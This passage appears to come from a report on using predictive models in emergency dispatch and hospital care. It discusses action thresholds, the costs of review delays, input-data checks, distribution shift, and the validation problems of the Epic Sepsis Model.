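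The trial also can't separate the effect of allocating readers from the effect of the AI's other help. Radiologists saw the risk scores, and for scores of 8 to 10 the software also marked suspicious areas on the images. Those marks may account for many of the extra cancers. But the reduction in readings came directly from using one radiologist for most examinations.

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* compares MASAI with two other prospective studies and advises against combining their results because the studies addressed different questions. ScreenTrustCAD replaced one of two radiologists with AI, and AI-STREAM gave AI support to a single radiologist. Neither study allocated readers by risk score.

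In MASAI, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, which was a safeguard against confident errors by the software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* suggests why this matters. When researchers applied the software version used in MASAI to past Norwegian examinations, only 45% of interval cancers received a score of 10. Under MASAI's rule, the examinations for the other 55% would have had one reader instead of two. If the software had cleared low-scoring examinations by itself, no radiologist would have read them.

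A screening mammogram can wait for a second radiologist. A dispatch centre could adapt the design by having one dispatcher answer every call and a second join the calls with the highest risk scores. But the second dispatcher would have to be free within seconds, so the first would need to act without waiting.

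## How much delay and how many false alarms is a check worth?

A check that delays an emergency response can still be worthwhile if it prevents enough errors. To work out how many are enough, an agency first needs to know how likely an emergency must be to justify a response.

### The action threshold

Suppose that a patient has a probability *p* of needing an ambulance. Let *C* be the harm of sending one needlessly and *B* the benefit of sending one when the patient needs it, measured in the same units. On average, sending does more good than harm when

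*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*,

which rearranges to

*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *B*).

If sending an ambulance to a patient who needs it does 100 units of good and a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, the threshold for sending one is a 1 ÷ 101 chance that the patient needs it, or about 1%. A dispatcher should then send an ambulance to a patient with a 2% chance of needing it, even though 98 in 100 such trips are needless.

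Other systems suggest withholding an ambulance, as Seattle's does when it prompts dispatchers to route a caller to a nurse. The formula still applies, but *p* is now the probability that the patient does not need an ambulance. *C* is the harm of withholding an ambulance from somebody who needs it (100), and *B* is the benefit of keeping an ambulance free (1). The threshold is 100 ÷ 101, or about 99%.

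With these harms, both thresholds are a 1% chance that the patient needs an ambulance. But an agency that compares the two systems by how often they are right could easily keep the wrong one. Among 100 "send" alerts that are right 5% of the time, the five correct ones prevent 500 units of harm and the 95 false ones cause 95. Among 100 "withhold" suggestions that are right 97% of the time, the correct ones prevent 97 units and the three wrong ones cause 300.

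A safety net can lower the threshold for withholding an ambulance. If a nurse calls every diverted caller back within ten minutes, wrongly withholding an ambulance might do 20 units of harm instead of 100, and the threshold would fall to about 95%. The same formula can set other triggers, such as the forecast probability at which an agency releases aid before a flood, provided the probabilities are calibrated.

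### What a delay costs

A review before action stops some false alarms, but it makes every true case wait. Suppose that the review takes *t* minutes and each minute does *d* units of harm to a patient who needs help. The reviewer stops a share *r* of the false alarms and wrongly rejects a share *w* of the true cases. The review is worthwhile only if

(1 − *p*) × *r* × *C* > *p* × (*d* × *t* + *w* × *B*),

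where *B* is the benefit that was still available after the wait.

For cardiac arrest, the harm from each minute of delay is large but uncertain. *Race against time*, a Swedish thesis on dispatch centres, reports that the chance of survival falls by about 10% for each minute without CPR and defibrillation (an electric shock that can restore the heart's rhythm). If that means 10 percentage points, a 20-second review lowers each patient's chance by about 3.3 points. If it means a tenth of the patient's remaining chance, the review lowers an average American patient's chance, which is about 9%, by only about 0.3 points.

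Of 1,000 alerts like Copenhagen's, 178 would be true and 822 false. About 36% of the false alerts there were on calls that did not already get a full cardiac arrest response, so a perfect reviewer would prevent about 292 needless responses. Making the 178 patients with true alerts wait 20 seconds would cause about 5.9 deaths on the higher estimate and 0.5 on the lower. The review would therefore be worthwhile only if needless responses caused more than one death per 49 responses on the higher estimate, or one per 550 on the lower. In a service with spare vehicles, the death rate from needless responses is probably well below the first threshold, and perhaps below the second.

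This calculation assumes that nobody starts treatment during the review, and the loss would be smaller if the caller was already giving compressions. *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a review of research on telephone CPR, links every 30 seconds of delay in detecting an arrest to a 3% decrease in good neurological recovery. Dispatchers may take longest to detect arrests in the patients who are hardest to save, which would make the delay look more harmful than it is.

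Reviewers also make errors, and Copenhagen's dispatchers missed about 8% of the arrests that the model had flagged. A reviewer who wrongly rejected the same share would turn away 14 of the 178 patients. If recognising an arrest raises survival by 10 percentage points, as in the invented figure used earlier for Copenhagen, those rejections would cause about 1.4 deaths, which is more than the lower estimate of deaths from the delay. A faster review that rejects more true cases may therefore do more harm than a slower one.

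The benefit of acting also shrinks with delay. Cho and Sohn (2026), in *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation?*, used a South Korean national registry to estimate how much bystander CPR raises the chance of surviving without severe brain damage. The gain fell from 12.2 percentage points to 9.2 and then 3.8 as the delay before the emergency call grew. In 70% of otherwise eligible cases, the registry did not record whether a bystander gave CPR, so the exact figures are uncertain. If *B* falls by two-thirds and *C* stays the same, an action threshold of 1% rises to about 3%.

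### Evidence that builds up during a call

A dispatcher who waits ten more seconds usually has a better idea of what is wrong, but starts helping ten seconds later. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a method for deciding when to stop collecting evidence, called the sequential probability ratio test. It uses a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the evidence would be if the patient were in cardiac arrest with how probable it would be otherwise. The centre first chooses *α*, the share of non-arrests it is willing to flag, and *β*, the share of arrests it is willing to miss. The test then runs as follows:

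1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After each new piece of evidence, multiply the ratio by the likelihood ratio for that evidence.
3. If the result reaches (1 − *β*) ÷ *α*, stop and treat the call as an arrest.
4. If it falls to *β* ÷ (1 − *α*), stop and treat the call as something else.
5. Otherwise, keep listening.

With the Copenhagen model's error rates (*α* = 0.026 and *β* = 0.15), the boundaries are about 33 and 0.15. As an invented example, suppose that "he's not waking up" is ten times as common in arrests as in other calls, and a description of snoring is four times as common. The first phrase takes the ratio to 10, so the dispatcher keeps listening. The second takes it to 40, which crosses the upper boundary. Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two phrases are independent given the patient's condition. With a base rate of 0.7%, a ratio of 33 corresponds to a 19% probability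 of an arrest.

When the pieces of evidence are independent and equally informative on average, Wald's test requires fewer of them on average than any other test with the same error rates. But this measure treats every wait for evidence as equally harmful, whereas in an emergency call waiting mainly harms patients who are in cardiac arrest. A centre may therefore want to lower the upper boundary so that CPR starts earlier, even though this causes more false alarms. It also needs to be cautious about ruling out arrest at the lower boundary, because a patient who is breathing at 30 seconds can stop breathing by 90 seconds.

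Lowering the boundary all the way to the action threshold would trigger too many full responses. A threshold of 1% is barely above the 0.7% base rate, so almost any worrying word would be enough. That would be reasonable if the dispatcher had to decide at once, but one more question about breathing may resolve the uncertainty in a few seconds.

This trade-off differs between existing systems. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, from a company that sells AI services, summarises research on DyLM-OHCA, a language model built on 158,973 transcripts of South Korean emergency calls. ILCOR (2024), an international committee on resuscitation, gives figures for an earlier test of the Copenhagen model and for the dispatchers it was compared with. The last column shows how many false alarms each false positive rate would produce among the 9,930 calls without a cardiac arrest in the illustrative 10,000.

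| | Median time to recognition | False positive rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DyLM-OHCA | 19.7 seconds | 7.6% | 755 |
| Earlier Copenhagen test, model | 44 seconds | 2.7% | 268 |
| Earlier Copenhagen test, dispatchers | 54 seconds | 1.2% | 119 |

If the Korean and Copenhagen models both found 60 of the 70 arrests, the Korean model would give about 24 minutes of earlier warning in total but raise 487 more false alarms, or about 20 for each minute gained. The comparison is rough because the languages, callers and measurement methods differ.

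In more than half of the Korean model's false alarms, the risk score fell early as the conversation continued, whereas in true arrests it stayed high. A centre could use this pattern to respond in two steps. When the score first crossed the threshold, the dispatcher would ask again about breathing, which takes a few seconds. If the score stayed high or the answer was worrying, the dispatcher would send the full response.

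### How a short review becomes a long wait

The delay *t* includes the time a case spends waiting for a reviewer. When one reviewer takes cases in order, cases arrive at random and some reviews take much longer than others, a standard formula from queueing theory gives

average time until the review is finished = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate).

The service rate is the number of cases a reviewer could finish in an hour without a break. A reviewer who averages two minutes per case has a service rate of 30.

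| Cases arriving per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time until the review is finished |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 4 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 10 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 60 minutes |

The wait grows so steeply because a busy reviewer has little spare time to clear a backlog and cannot save up idle time from quiet spells. Even a 20-second check takes 200 seconds on average, including the wait, when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time. *Association Between Delay to First Shock and Successful First-Shock Ventricular Fibrillation Termination* proposes a target of six minutes or less from the emergency call to the first shock. A 200-second review would use more than half of that time.

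After a disaster, cases can arrive faster than anyone can review them, and the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing. Suppose an earthquake raises arrivals from 15 an hour to 45 for four hours. The reviewer still finishes 30 an hour, so the queue grows by 15 an hour and reaches 60. A case that joins at that point waits about two hours, whereas the procedure takes four minutes on an ordinary day. When arrivals return to normal, the reviewer needs another four hours to clear the backlog, so the delays last for most of a working day.

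Halving the review to one minute would raise the service rate to 60 an hour and bring the average time back to four minutes, even during the surge. But a rushed reviewer would probably catch fewer errors. A second reviewer would reduce the delay without that loss, but the centre might not be able to find one during a disaster.

Managers can also decide in advance when to stop requiring review before action. They can use the delay inequality to find the longest wait at which a review still does more good than harm, then divide that wait by the average review time to get a limit on the queue. If the longest acceptable wait is ten minutes and each review takes two, the limit is about five cases. Once that many are waiting, staff should act on new cases first and have them reviewed afterwards.

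### What obeying every Copenhagen alert would have meant

If dispatchers had seen and obeyed every alert in the 16-month trial, they would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests, 22 in the group that saw the alerts and 32 in the group that did not. Blomberg and colleagues counted 4,283 false alerts. On 2,764 of those calls, the patient got a full cardiac arrest response anyway. The other 1,519 would each have added an emergency ambulance response, raising the total by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968.

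Obeying the alert would have changed the response to 1,573 calls, of which 54 (3.4%) were arrests. That is about 28 extra responses for each extra arrest recognised, and about three extra responses a day in a region of 1.8 million people. The 3.4% is the figure to compare with the action threshold. The alerts' positive predictive value of 17.8% is too high for this comparison, because dispatchers recognised most of the flagged arrests without obeying the alert. On these numbers, obeying every alert would be worthwhile if the benefit of recognising one more arrest outweighed the burden of 28 needless responses.

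The ratio leaves out the benefit of speed. If dispatchers had obeyed the alerts, they would also have recognised the other 600 arrests about 20 seconds sooner, a total of 200 minutes. At the two estimates of harm per minute used above, that would save between about 2 and 20 lives. Recognising the 54 extra arrests would save about 5, if recognition raises survival by 10 percentage points. Most of the value of obeying the alerts might therefore come from patients whose arrests dispatchers would have recognised anyway.

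The 2.7% increase also leaves out the extra work for physician-staffed vehicles. The protocol sends one with each ambulance, and a region normally has far fewer of them than ambulances, so their workload would probably rise by a larger percentage.

### Acting first and reviewing afterwards

A service can avoid delaying patients by sending an ambulance as soon as there is an alert and reviewing the call while the crew drives. If reviewers identified each false alarm after three minutes and recalled the crew, Copenhagen's 1,519 extra responses would take about 76 hours of ambulance time before the recalls, compared with 1,519 hours if each crew spent an hour on the job. A reviewer can still do harm by recalling an ambulance from a patient who needs it, so a recall should require strong evidence, just as withholding an ambulance does.

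This works when a vehicle is free, someone does the review, and the crew is easy to reach. English ambulance services apply a version of it to category 2 calls, which are serious but not immediately life-threatening. A clinician "validates" some of these calls by reassessing the patient's need by telephone. Training slides from SECAmb (2025), the ambulance service for the south-east coast, tell staff to send any available ambulance even if the call is still awaiting validation. When no ambulance is available, the clinician can review the call while the patient would be waiting anyway, so the review adds no delay.

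When vehicles are scarce, acting before checking can harm other patients. Turner (2017) reported that services in England were under pressure to meet response time targets and often sent vehicles before they knew what was wrong. As a result, several vehicles went to the same patient, dispatchers repeatedly stood crews down, and other patients waited a long time.

England then tried a scheme called Dispatch on Disposition, which gave call handlers more time to assess less urgent patients before sending a vehicle. Call handlers first asked short questions to identify the most urgent cases, and sent help to those at once. For other calls in the east of England, the time limit rose from 60 seconds to 240, according to EEAST's *Trust joins pilot that sees extra 999 call triage time*.

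In *Ambulance Response Programme*, Turner, Jacques and colleagues (2017) compared the pilot services with others before and after the change. Of 30 performance measures, 23 improved. Dispatchers cancelled fewer vehicles on the way to a patient, and the researchers estimated that the change could free about 10,200 vehicle responses a week across England. Taking longer to decide on most calls also helped the first vehicle reach the most urgent patients sooner.

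The risk fell on urgent patients whom the first questions missed. In most services, those questions identified about 75% of the most urgent calls and cardiac arrests before the full assessment began. The remaining quarter could wait up to four minutes for a vehicle. The evaluation found no serious incidents linked to the change, but services may not notice such harm. A death after an unrecognised cardiac arrest may not seem unusual to staff, because most patients in cardiac arrest die anyway.

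The action threshold depends on how scarce ambulances are, as an example with invented figures shows. In a city with many ambulances, a needless response might have a 0.1% chance of delaying help to another critical patient by 5 minutes, an average delay of 0.005 minutes. In a rural county with two ambulances, it might have a 2% chance of causing a 20-minute delay, an average of 0.4 minutes. If acting on a true alert brings help 5 minutes sooner, the action threshold is 0.1% in the city and 7.4% in the county. An alert with a 3.4% chance of making a useful difference, as in Copenhagen, would justify sending an ambulance in the city, but in the county the dispatcher should ask another question first.

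NHS England told HSJ, a health service trade journal, that West Midlands had begun delaying some category 2 ambulances by up to 23 minutes so that clinicians could validate the calls. Three other services in the pilot validated about 40% of their category 2 calls but sent ambulances as soon as they were available. The pilot reduced ambulance journeys by 4%, with no reported adverse incidents. This does not show that a 23-minute delay is safe, because most of the services did not hold ambulances back.

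### Who sets the ratio?

Researchers can measure how many needless responses it takes to find one more cardiac arrest. Whether 28 is too many depends on how people value that patient's chance of survival against a longer wait for someone else. Engineers have no special authority to make that judgment, but the engineer who sets the alert threshold makes it by default if nobody else does.

Professional bodies and governments influence the choice through their targets. The American Heart Association's goal is for dispatchers to recognise 75% of cardiac arrests that happen outside hospital. *Swedish dispatchers’ compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* found that dispatchers recognised 79% of 936 arrests. But a goal for recognition alone doesn't limit false alarms.

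Response time targets affect how long a review can take. In England, the targets are seven minutes for life-threatening (category 1) cases and 18 minutes for category 2, according to NHS Providers (2026), which represents health service organisations. NHS England has temporarily relaxed the category 2 target to 30 minutes, which gives clinicians 12 more minutes before a response counts as late but does not slow the patient's illness.

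Wales changed its response categories as well as its targets. A national review group found that the most urgent category was too broad, which wasted resources (Swinburn, 2026). A broad category makes staff treat all its patients as if they were above the action threshold, even though their chances of needing immediate help differ widely. In July 2025, Wales began a 12-month pilot with five new categories and rapid clinical screening for some calls.

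Governments do not always assess these trade-offs before services make them. In May 2025, a member of the British parliament asked what assessment the government had made of extending the London and West Midlands category 2 pilots nationwide. In *Ambulance Services*, the health minister Smyth (2025) replied that it had made none, and pointed to guidance recommending more clinical assessment of emergency calls.

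An agency can make the choice openly by writing down how many needless responses it would accept to find one more cardiac arrest. Its medical director and the public body that oversees it could agree on the number, and engineers could convert it into a probability threshold. A limit of 28 needless responses gives a threshold of 1 ÷ 29, or about 3.4%. If the agency lost vehicles and cut the limit to 10, the threshold would rise to about 9%.

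## How is input data checked before a model uses it?

An alert threshold of 3.4% works as intended only if the model's probabilities are right, and they can be badly wrong if the model receives a weight in the wrong unit or another patient's blood test results. Software can run most input checks in well under a second, so they cause delays only when the data fail and the service has to decide what to do instead.

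### Checks on a single value

The simplest check is whether a value has the right format and unit. Suppose a patient weighs 154 pounds (70 kg), and a nurse types 154 into a field meant for kilograms. At 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram, a common starting dose in sepsis, dosing software would recommend 4.6 litres instead of 2.1. The entry passes a format check because it is a number, and it passes a range check because some people weigh 154 kg. Software could catch the error by requiring a unit with every weight, or by comparing the entry with the patient's weight at the last visit.

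Range checks need care in emergencies, because very sick people have extreme readings. A recorded body temperature of 370 °C is missing a decimal point, but 24 °C, though rare, can be a true reading from someone rescued from cold water. If engineers set a single limit to remove abnormal values, the check can discard readings from the patients who most need an alert. Setting two limits is safer, because the software can then reject only impossible values and ask staff to confirm rare ones.

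A value that was correct when it was recorded can also be too old to use. If a caller is in a car moving at 90 km/h, a position recorded two minutes ago is 3 km out. The acceptable age depends on how fast the value changes. A heart rate is out of date within minutes, while a date of birth never is. The software also needs the time of the measurement, which may differ from the time it was entered. If a nurse enters a 10:00 blood pressure reading at 11:30, it can appear 90 minutes newer than it is.

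### Missing, duplicated and misplaced data

A blank field in a patient's record can carry information. If there is no lactate result (a blood test that doctors use to judge how severe sepsis is), the doctor may have seen no reason to order the test, or the laboratory may be running late. A model built on records where a blank usually meant the doctor was not worried will treat a blank as a sign of lower risk, even when the laboratory's analyser has broken down.

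Engineers often fill gaps in the data with a likely value. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe software at a Boston-area hospital group that assumed a patient was breathing room air if nobody had recorded how they were receiving oxygen. Most patients are breathing room air, but an oxygen saturation of 94% is nearly normal on room air and worrying on high-flow oxygen, so a forgotten entry could make a very sick patient look well. The group left all other missing values blank, which the model could handle directly.

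Duplicates matter most when many people report the same event. If 30 drivers call about one motorway crash, a program that counts calls will greatly overestimate the need for ambulances. Software can merge calls that are close together in time and place, but it may treat a second crash 300 metres away as part of the first. Missing a crash does more harm than counting one twice, so a dispatcher should be able to see the merged calls and split them.

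Mistakes of identity and location are hard to spot because each value is real but belongs to another person or place. Two swapped blood samples pass every format and range check. If a daughter calls about her father in another town, her phone's location is accurate but doesn't show where help is needed. Dispatchers therefore ask for the address, and a laboratory can compare a new result with the patient's earlier ones.

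Comparing independent sources can expose errors that no single-source check would find. If a finger sensor and a heart monitor both measure a patient's pulse, and each is independently wrong 5% of the time, at least one is wrong in 9.75% of readings (1 − 0.95²), but both are wrong in only 0.25%. A mismatch would reveal about 97% of the readings that contain an error, though nearly one reading in ten would need an extra check. The comparison is much less useful if the sources share an origin. For example, two aid agencies may both report that a bridge is down because they spoke to the same village official.

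### Does the case resemble the training data?

Data can pass all these checks and still be of a kind the model was not built for. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes Duggal and colleagues' evaluation of software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The software's sensitivity was 87% in earlier validation, but between 60% and 80% in public clinics in northern India. Its specificity in the clinics was as low as 14%, which means it flagged up to 86 of every 100 healthy people. This was partly because the clinics used cameras that photograph the eye without drops to widen the pupil, and the images were poorer than those in the validation.

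A program that scores image quality before the model runs could prompt the operator to take another picture while the patient is still in the chair, which adds about a minute. More general programs measure how much a new case differs from the training data and flag it if the difference exceeds a set limit. The model may still be right about an unusual case or wrong about one that looks familiar, so a flag is better used as a reason to check the case again than as proof of an error.

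### Speech recognition errors

In emergency calls, the input to the model is often a transcript, which already contains another program's errors. Engineers usually measure these with the word error rate:

word error rate = (words replaced + words left out + words added) ÷ words actually spoken.

The word error rate counts every word equally. A 100-word transcript that omits only the "not" from "he's not breathing" has an error rate of 1%, but it is far more dangerous than one that gets 20 greetings and filler words wrong and has a rate of 20%. A dispatch centre learns more by counting how often the software makes mistakes in a short list of critical phrases.

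An emergency call centre also needs to count lost critical phrases separately for each accent and language. In an invented example, the transcription software loses the critical phrase in 5% of cardiac arrest calls when the caller's accent is familiar and in 20% when it is unfamiliar. The model would catch 85% of arrests from perfect transcripts but none without the phrase, so it catches about 81% of arrests in the first group and 68% in the second. If the second group makes up a tenth of callers, overall sensitivity is still above 79%, and a centre that looks only at the average would hardly notice the gap.

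When a caller switches language, software set to English may turn Somali or Polish speech into English words unrelated to what the caller said. The next program then processes the transcript as if it were correct. A language check on the audio can catch this before the model runs and connect an interpreter at the same time.

### What happens when a check fails

| Response | Example | Effect on speed | Main risk |
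|---|---|---|---|
| Block | Withhold the score when a blood test may belong to another patient | None for staff who carry on without it | The patient loses a correct warning |
| Flag | Show the score with "blood pressure 6 hours old" | A few seconds to read | Staff stop reading frequent flags |
| Fill in | Assume room air | None | A guess looks like a measurement |
| Fall back to a simpler rule | Use breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state when blood tests are missing | Almost none | The rule may be less accurate |
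| Send to a person | Ask the caller again, or repeat the measurement | Seconds to minutes, longer with a queue | Many checks fail at once |

Blocking input that fails a check can exclude the sickest patients' data, so it is not always the cautious choice. Patients who arrive critically ill have had few tests, and injured or shivering people are hard to measure. For example, the current version of the Epic Sepsis Model runs inside the hospital records software of the American company Epic Systems. The company advises hospitals to disregard the model's scores in a patient's first hour if a complete blood count (a routine blood test) has not come back, because those scores vary too much.

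*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) measured how many patients with sepsis would have no usable score in advance under that advice. At four American health systems, between 9.8% and 30.1% of patients with sepsis already met the criteria for it within that first hour and had no blood count, with the highest figure at the University of Michigan. The researchers left these patients out and set the threshold so that the model caught 60% of the rest. With them included, the model would have caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases in advance (0.6 × 0.699).

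Withholding those scores may still be right, since an erratic score could be worse than none. But the hospital then needs another way to assess patients in the first hour. The alert in the Saudi SCREEN trial needed no blood tests, so a similar rule could be used until the blood count arrives. The display should also show that there is no score, because staff may read a blank as low risk, as some clinicians may have done in Jabbour's experiment.

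Sending failed cases to a person works while failures are rare. Suppose a hospital's software checks 300 sets of readings an hour and 2% fail, so a nurse has six to sort out each hour. If the link to the laboratory breaks and 40% fail, the nurse has 120 an hour, and the queue grows as it did in the earthquake example. A hospital can prepare by setting a limit on the failure rate. Above that limit, the software stops sending each case to a person and switches every affected patient to the simpler rule.

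### The Epic Sepsis Model

The first version of the Epic Sepsis Model shows that accurate, complete and timely data can still mislead. Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. It scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

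*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, where a score of 6 or more raised an alert.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

These counts give a sensitivity of 33% (843 of 2,552) and a positive predictive value of 12% (843 of 6,971). Hadweh, Niset and colleagues (2025) quote both figures in *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. There were about seven false alerts for every true one. Alerts could have most helped patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, but the model identified only 183 of these patients, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

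Epic had reported much better results, partly because it used a different definition of sepsis. A Michigan researcher said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that the company had identified sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise.

The timing of the input data also matters. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders a blood culture, a lactate test or antibiotics, and the order appears in the patient's record. The first version of the sepsis model used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor was already treating the patient. This is a form of leakage, in which the data contain the answer the model is supposed to predict. The model then looks accurate on past records, but on the ward its alert arrives after the doctor has acted.

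Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the accuracy depended on this. They scored the model repeatedly on 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of them with sepsis, removing more of its later predictions each time.

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
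| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before an order for a blood culture | 0.53 | – | 6% |
| Before any order that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a higher top score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Several accounts wrongly present it as the share of cases found. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* says that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases, falling to 63% and then 53%, and the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) makes a similar mistake with the 53%. The paper's middle figure is 0.62, and the sensitivity column gives the shares of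 sepsis patients flagged.

In the bottom row, which covers alerts made before any order that suggested sepsis, 5% of the alerts were correct. Because 4.9% of all the patients had sepsis, a nurse could have done about as well by picking patients at random.

Leakage does not explain the whole drop. Less information of any kind is available early in a stay, and patients who develop sepsis quickly have fewer scores from which to take the highest. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing assessments, age and similar facts, with no doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, so the earlier timing may account for more than half of the fall in the last step. The test may also be too strict, because in 47% of the sepsis cases the first relevant order was for lactate, which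 doctors can request before they have concluded that a patient has sepsis.

An Epic spokesperson replied in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* that other organisations had used the same model in different workflows and published on its benefits for patients. The model did little to find patients whom nobody suspected of having sepsis, but it could still have benefits, since an alert about a patient whom one doctor already suspects might help a colleague act sooner.

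The ground truth can contain the same leak. The Sepsis-3 definition, which many models use for training, counts a patient only if staff ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If a model correctly flags a patient whom staff overlooked and never treated, a study using that definition records a false alarm. The recorded time of onset may also be late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians reviewed written versions of eight real cases and, on average, wanted to start antibiotics 7 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset.

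### Detecting distribution shift

Distribution shift is a change between the data a model was built on and the data it now receives. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) suggests that hospitals ask whether new devices are supplying the model's data. A new policy can also cause a shift. *The Need to Prioritize Model-Updating Processes in Clinical Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* gives the example of a model that has learned to associate lactate orders with sepsis. If the hospital starts testing more patients routinely, an order no longer indicates that a doctor suspects sepsis, and the model performs worse even though its code hasn't changed. Moving a model to another place also causes a shift. Epic's sepsis model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict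 depends on hospital factors*.

Engineers look for shift by comparing recent data with a reference period. One common measure is the population stability index. They divide the values of an input, or the model's scores, into groups, find the share of cases in each group for both periods, and add up

(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

over all the groups, where ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if the shares are identical. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 deserves a closer look and one above 0.25 is a large shift.

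Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the Epic sepsis model's daily alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 patient. The table compares the week that began three weeks before that patient with the week that began three weeks after.

| | Before | After | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 953 (9.4%) | 1,363 (20.5%) | 0.088 |
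| Patients without an alert | 9,206 (90.6%) | 5,271 (79.5%) | 0.015 |
| Total | 10,159 | 6,634 | 0.102 |

The index was about 0.002 one week after the first case and 0.03 after two weeks, and passed 0.1 only in the week shown. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them in April 2020, between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. On these pooled figures, an automatic monitor set at 0.1 would have been no faster than the nurses. The index reacts slowly here because most patients have no alert in either period. A service should therefore also watch the number of alerts, which had risen by 43%.

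Small services have the opposite problem. Even with no real change, the index averages roughly (number of groups − 1) ÷ (number of recent cases) when the reference period contains many cases. With ten groups and 100 calls a week, that average is 0.09, so chance alone would often push the index past 0.1. Such a centre should use fewer groups or compare whole months.

A shift in the data does not show that the model has become less accurate. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and a good model should raise more alerts for sicker patients. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not test whether the extra alerts were correct. Kamran's paper cites earlier work in which the model separated patients with and without sepsis about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. Michigan may therefore have switched off a model that was no less accurate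 than before. Switching it off was still defensible, because staff were short of time and the hospital's sepsis procedures were designed for bacterial infections.

Inputs can also look the same while their meaning changes. Digital Health Insights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* points out that COVID-19 altered the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. If as many patients had a fever as before, but a virus now caused half of the fevers, the index for temperature would be zero even though many more alerts were false. Comparing predictions with actual outcomes is the only way to detect this, and for sepsis that takes days or weeks.

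Slow changes in the data can also make a model less accurate. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) took an intensive care sepsis model built on data from patients admitted from 2008 to 2010 and tested it on patients admitted from 2017 to 2019. For every 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from the earlier period.

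Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, note that separate programs can examine the data while the model keeps running, so monitoring need not slow it down. They also warn that a model's accuracy can decline while ordinary measures of computer health, such as memory use, stay normal. Few of the 44 studies they reviewed had tested their methods in realistic conditions.

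### What happened to the model afterwards

Later studies also found that the first version performed poorly. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested it in two county emergency departments in Texas and found a sensitivity of 14.7%, a positive predictive value of 7.6% and a median warning time of zero minutes (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). A meta-analysis found that its average AUROC was 0.65, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

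Epic released a second version in 2022 that uses a different type of model and that each hospital can retrain on local patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital stays and emergency visits at the four health systems. The new version did better at every site, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Its AUROC fell by no more than about 0.03 when the researchers counted only predictions made before doctors ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, so it depends far less on doctors' suspicions than the old version did.

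Dutta and colleagues found a larger dependence when they ran the second version on 198,494 encounters with its scores hidden from staff. Its AUROC was 0.89 overall, but 0.75 when they counted only predictions made before the first lactate order. Removing predictions made after orders for cultures or antibiotics made no difference. The lactate result is hard to interpret because a summary measure of positive predictive value also rose, from 0.24 to 0.38. This suggests the remaining patients were a sicker group, in whom sepsis is harder to distinguish from other illness.

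Most alerts are still false. At the threshold that caught 60% of cases, the second version's positive predictive value was between 13% and 26%. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a much larger or smaller share of cases. The study did not test whether patients fared better.

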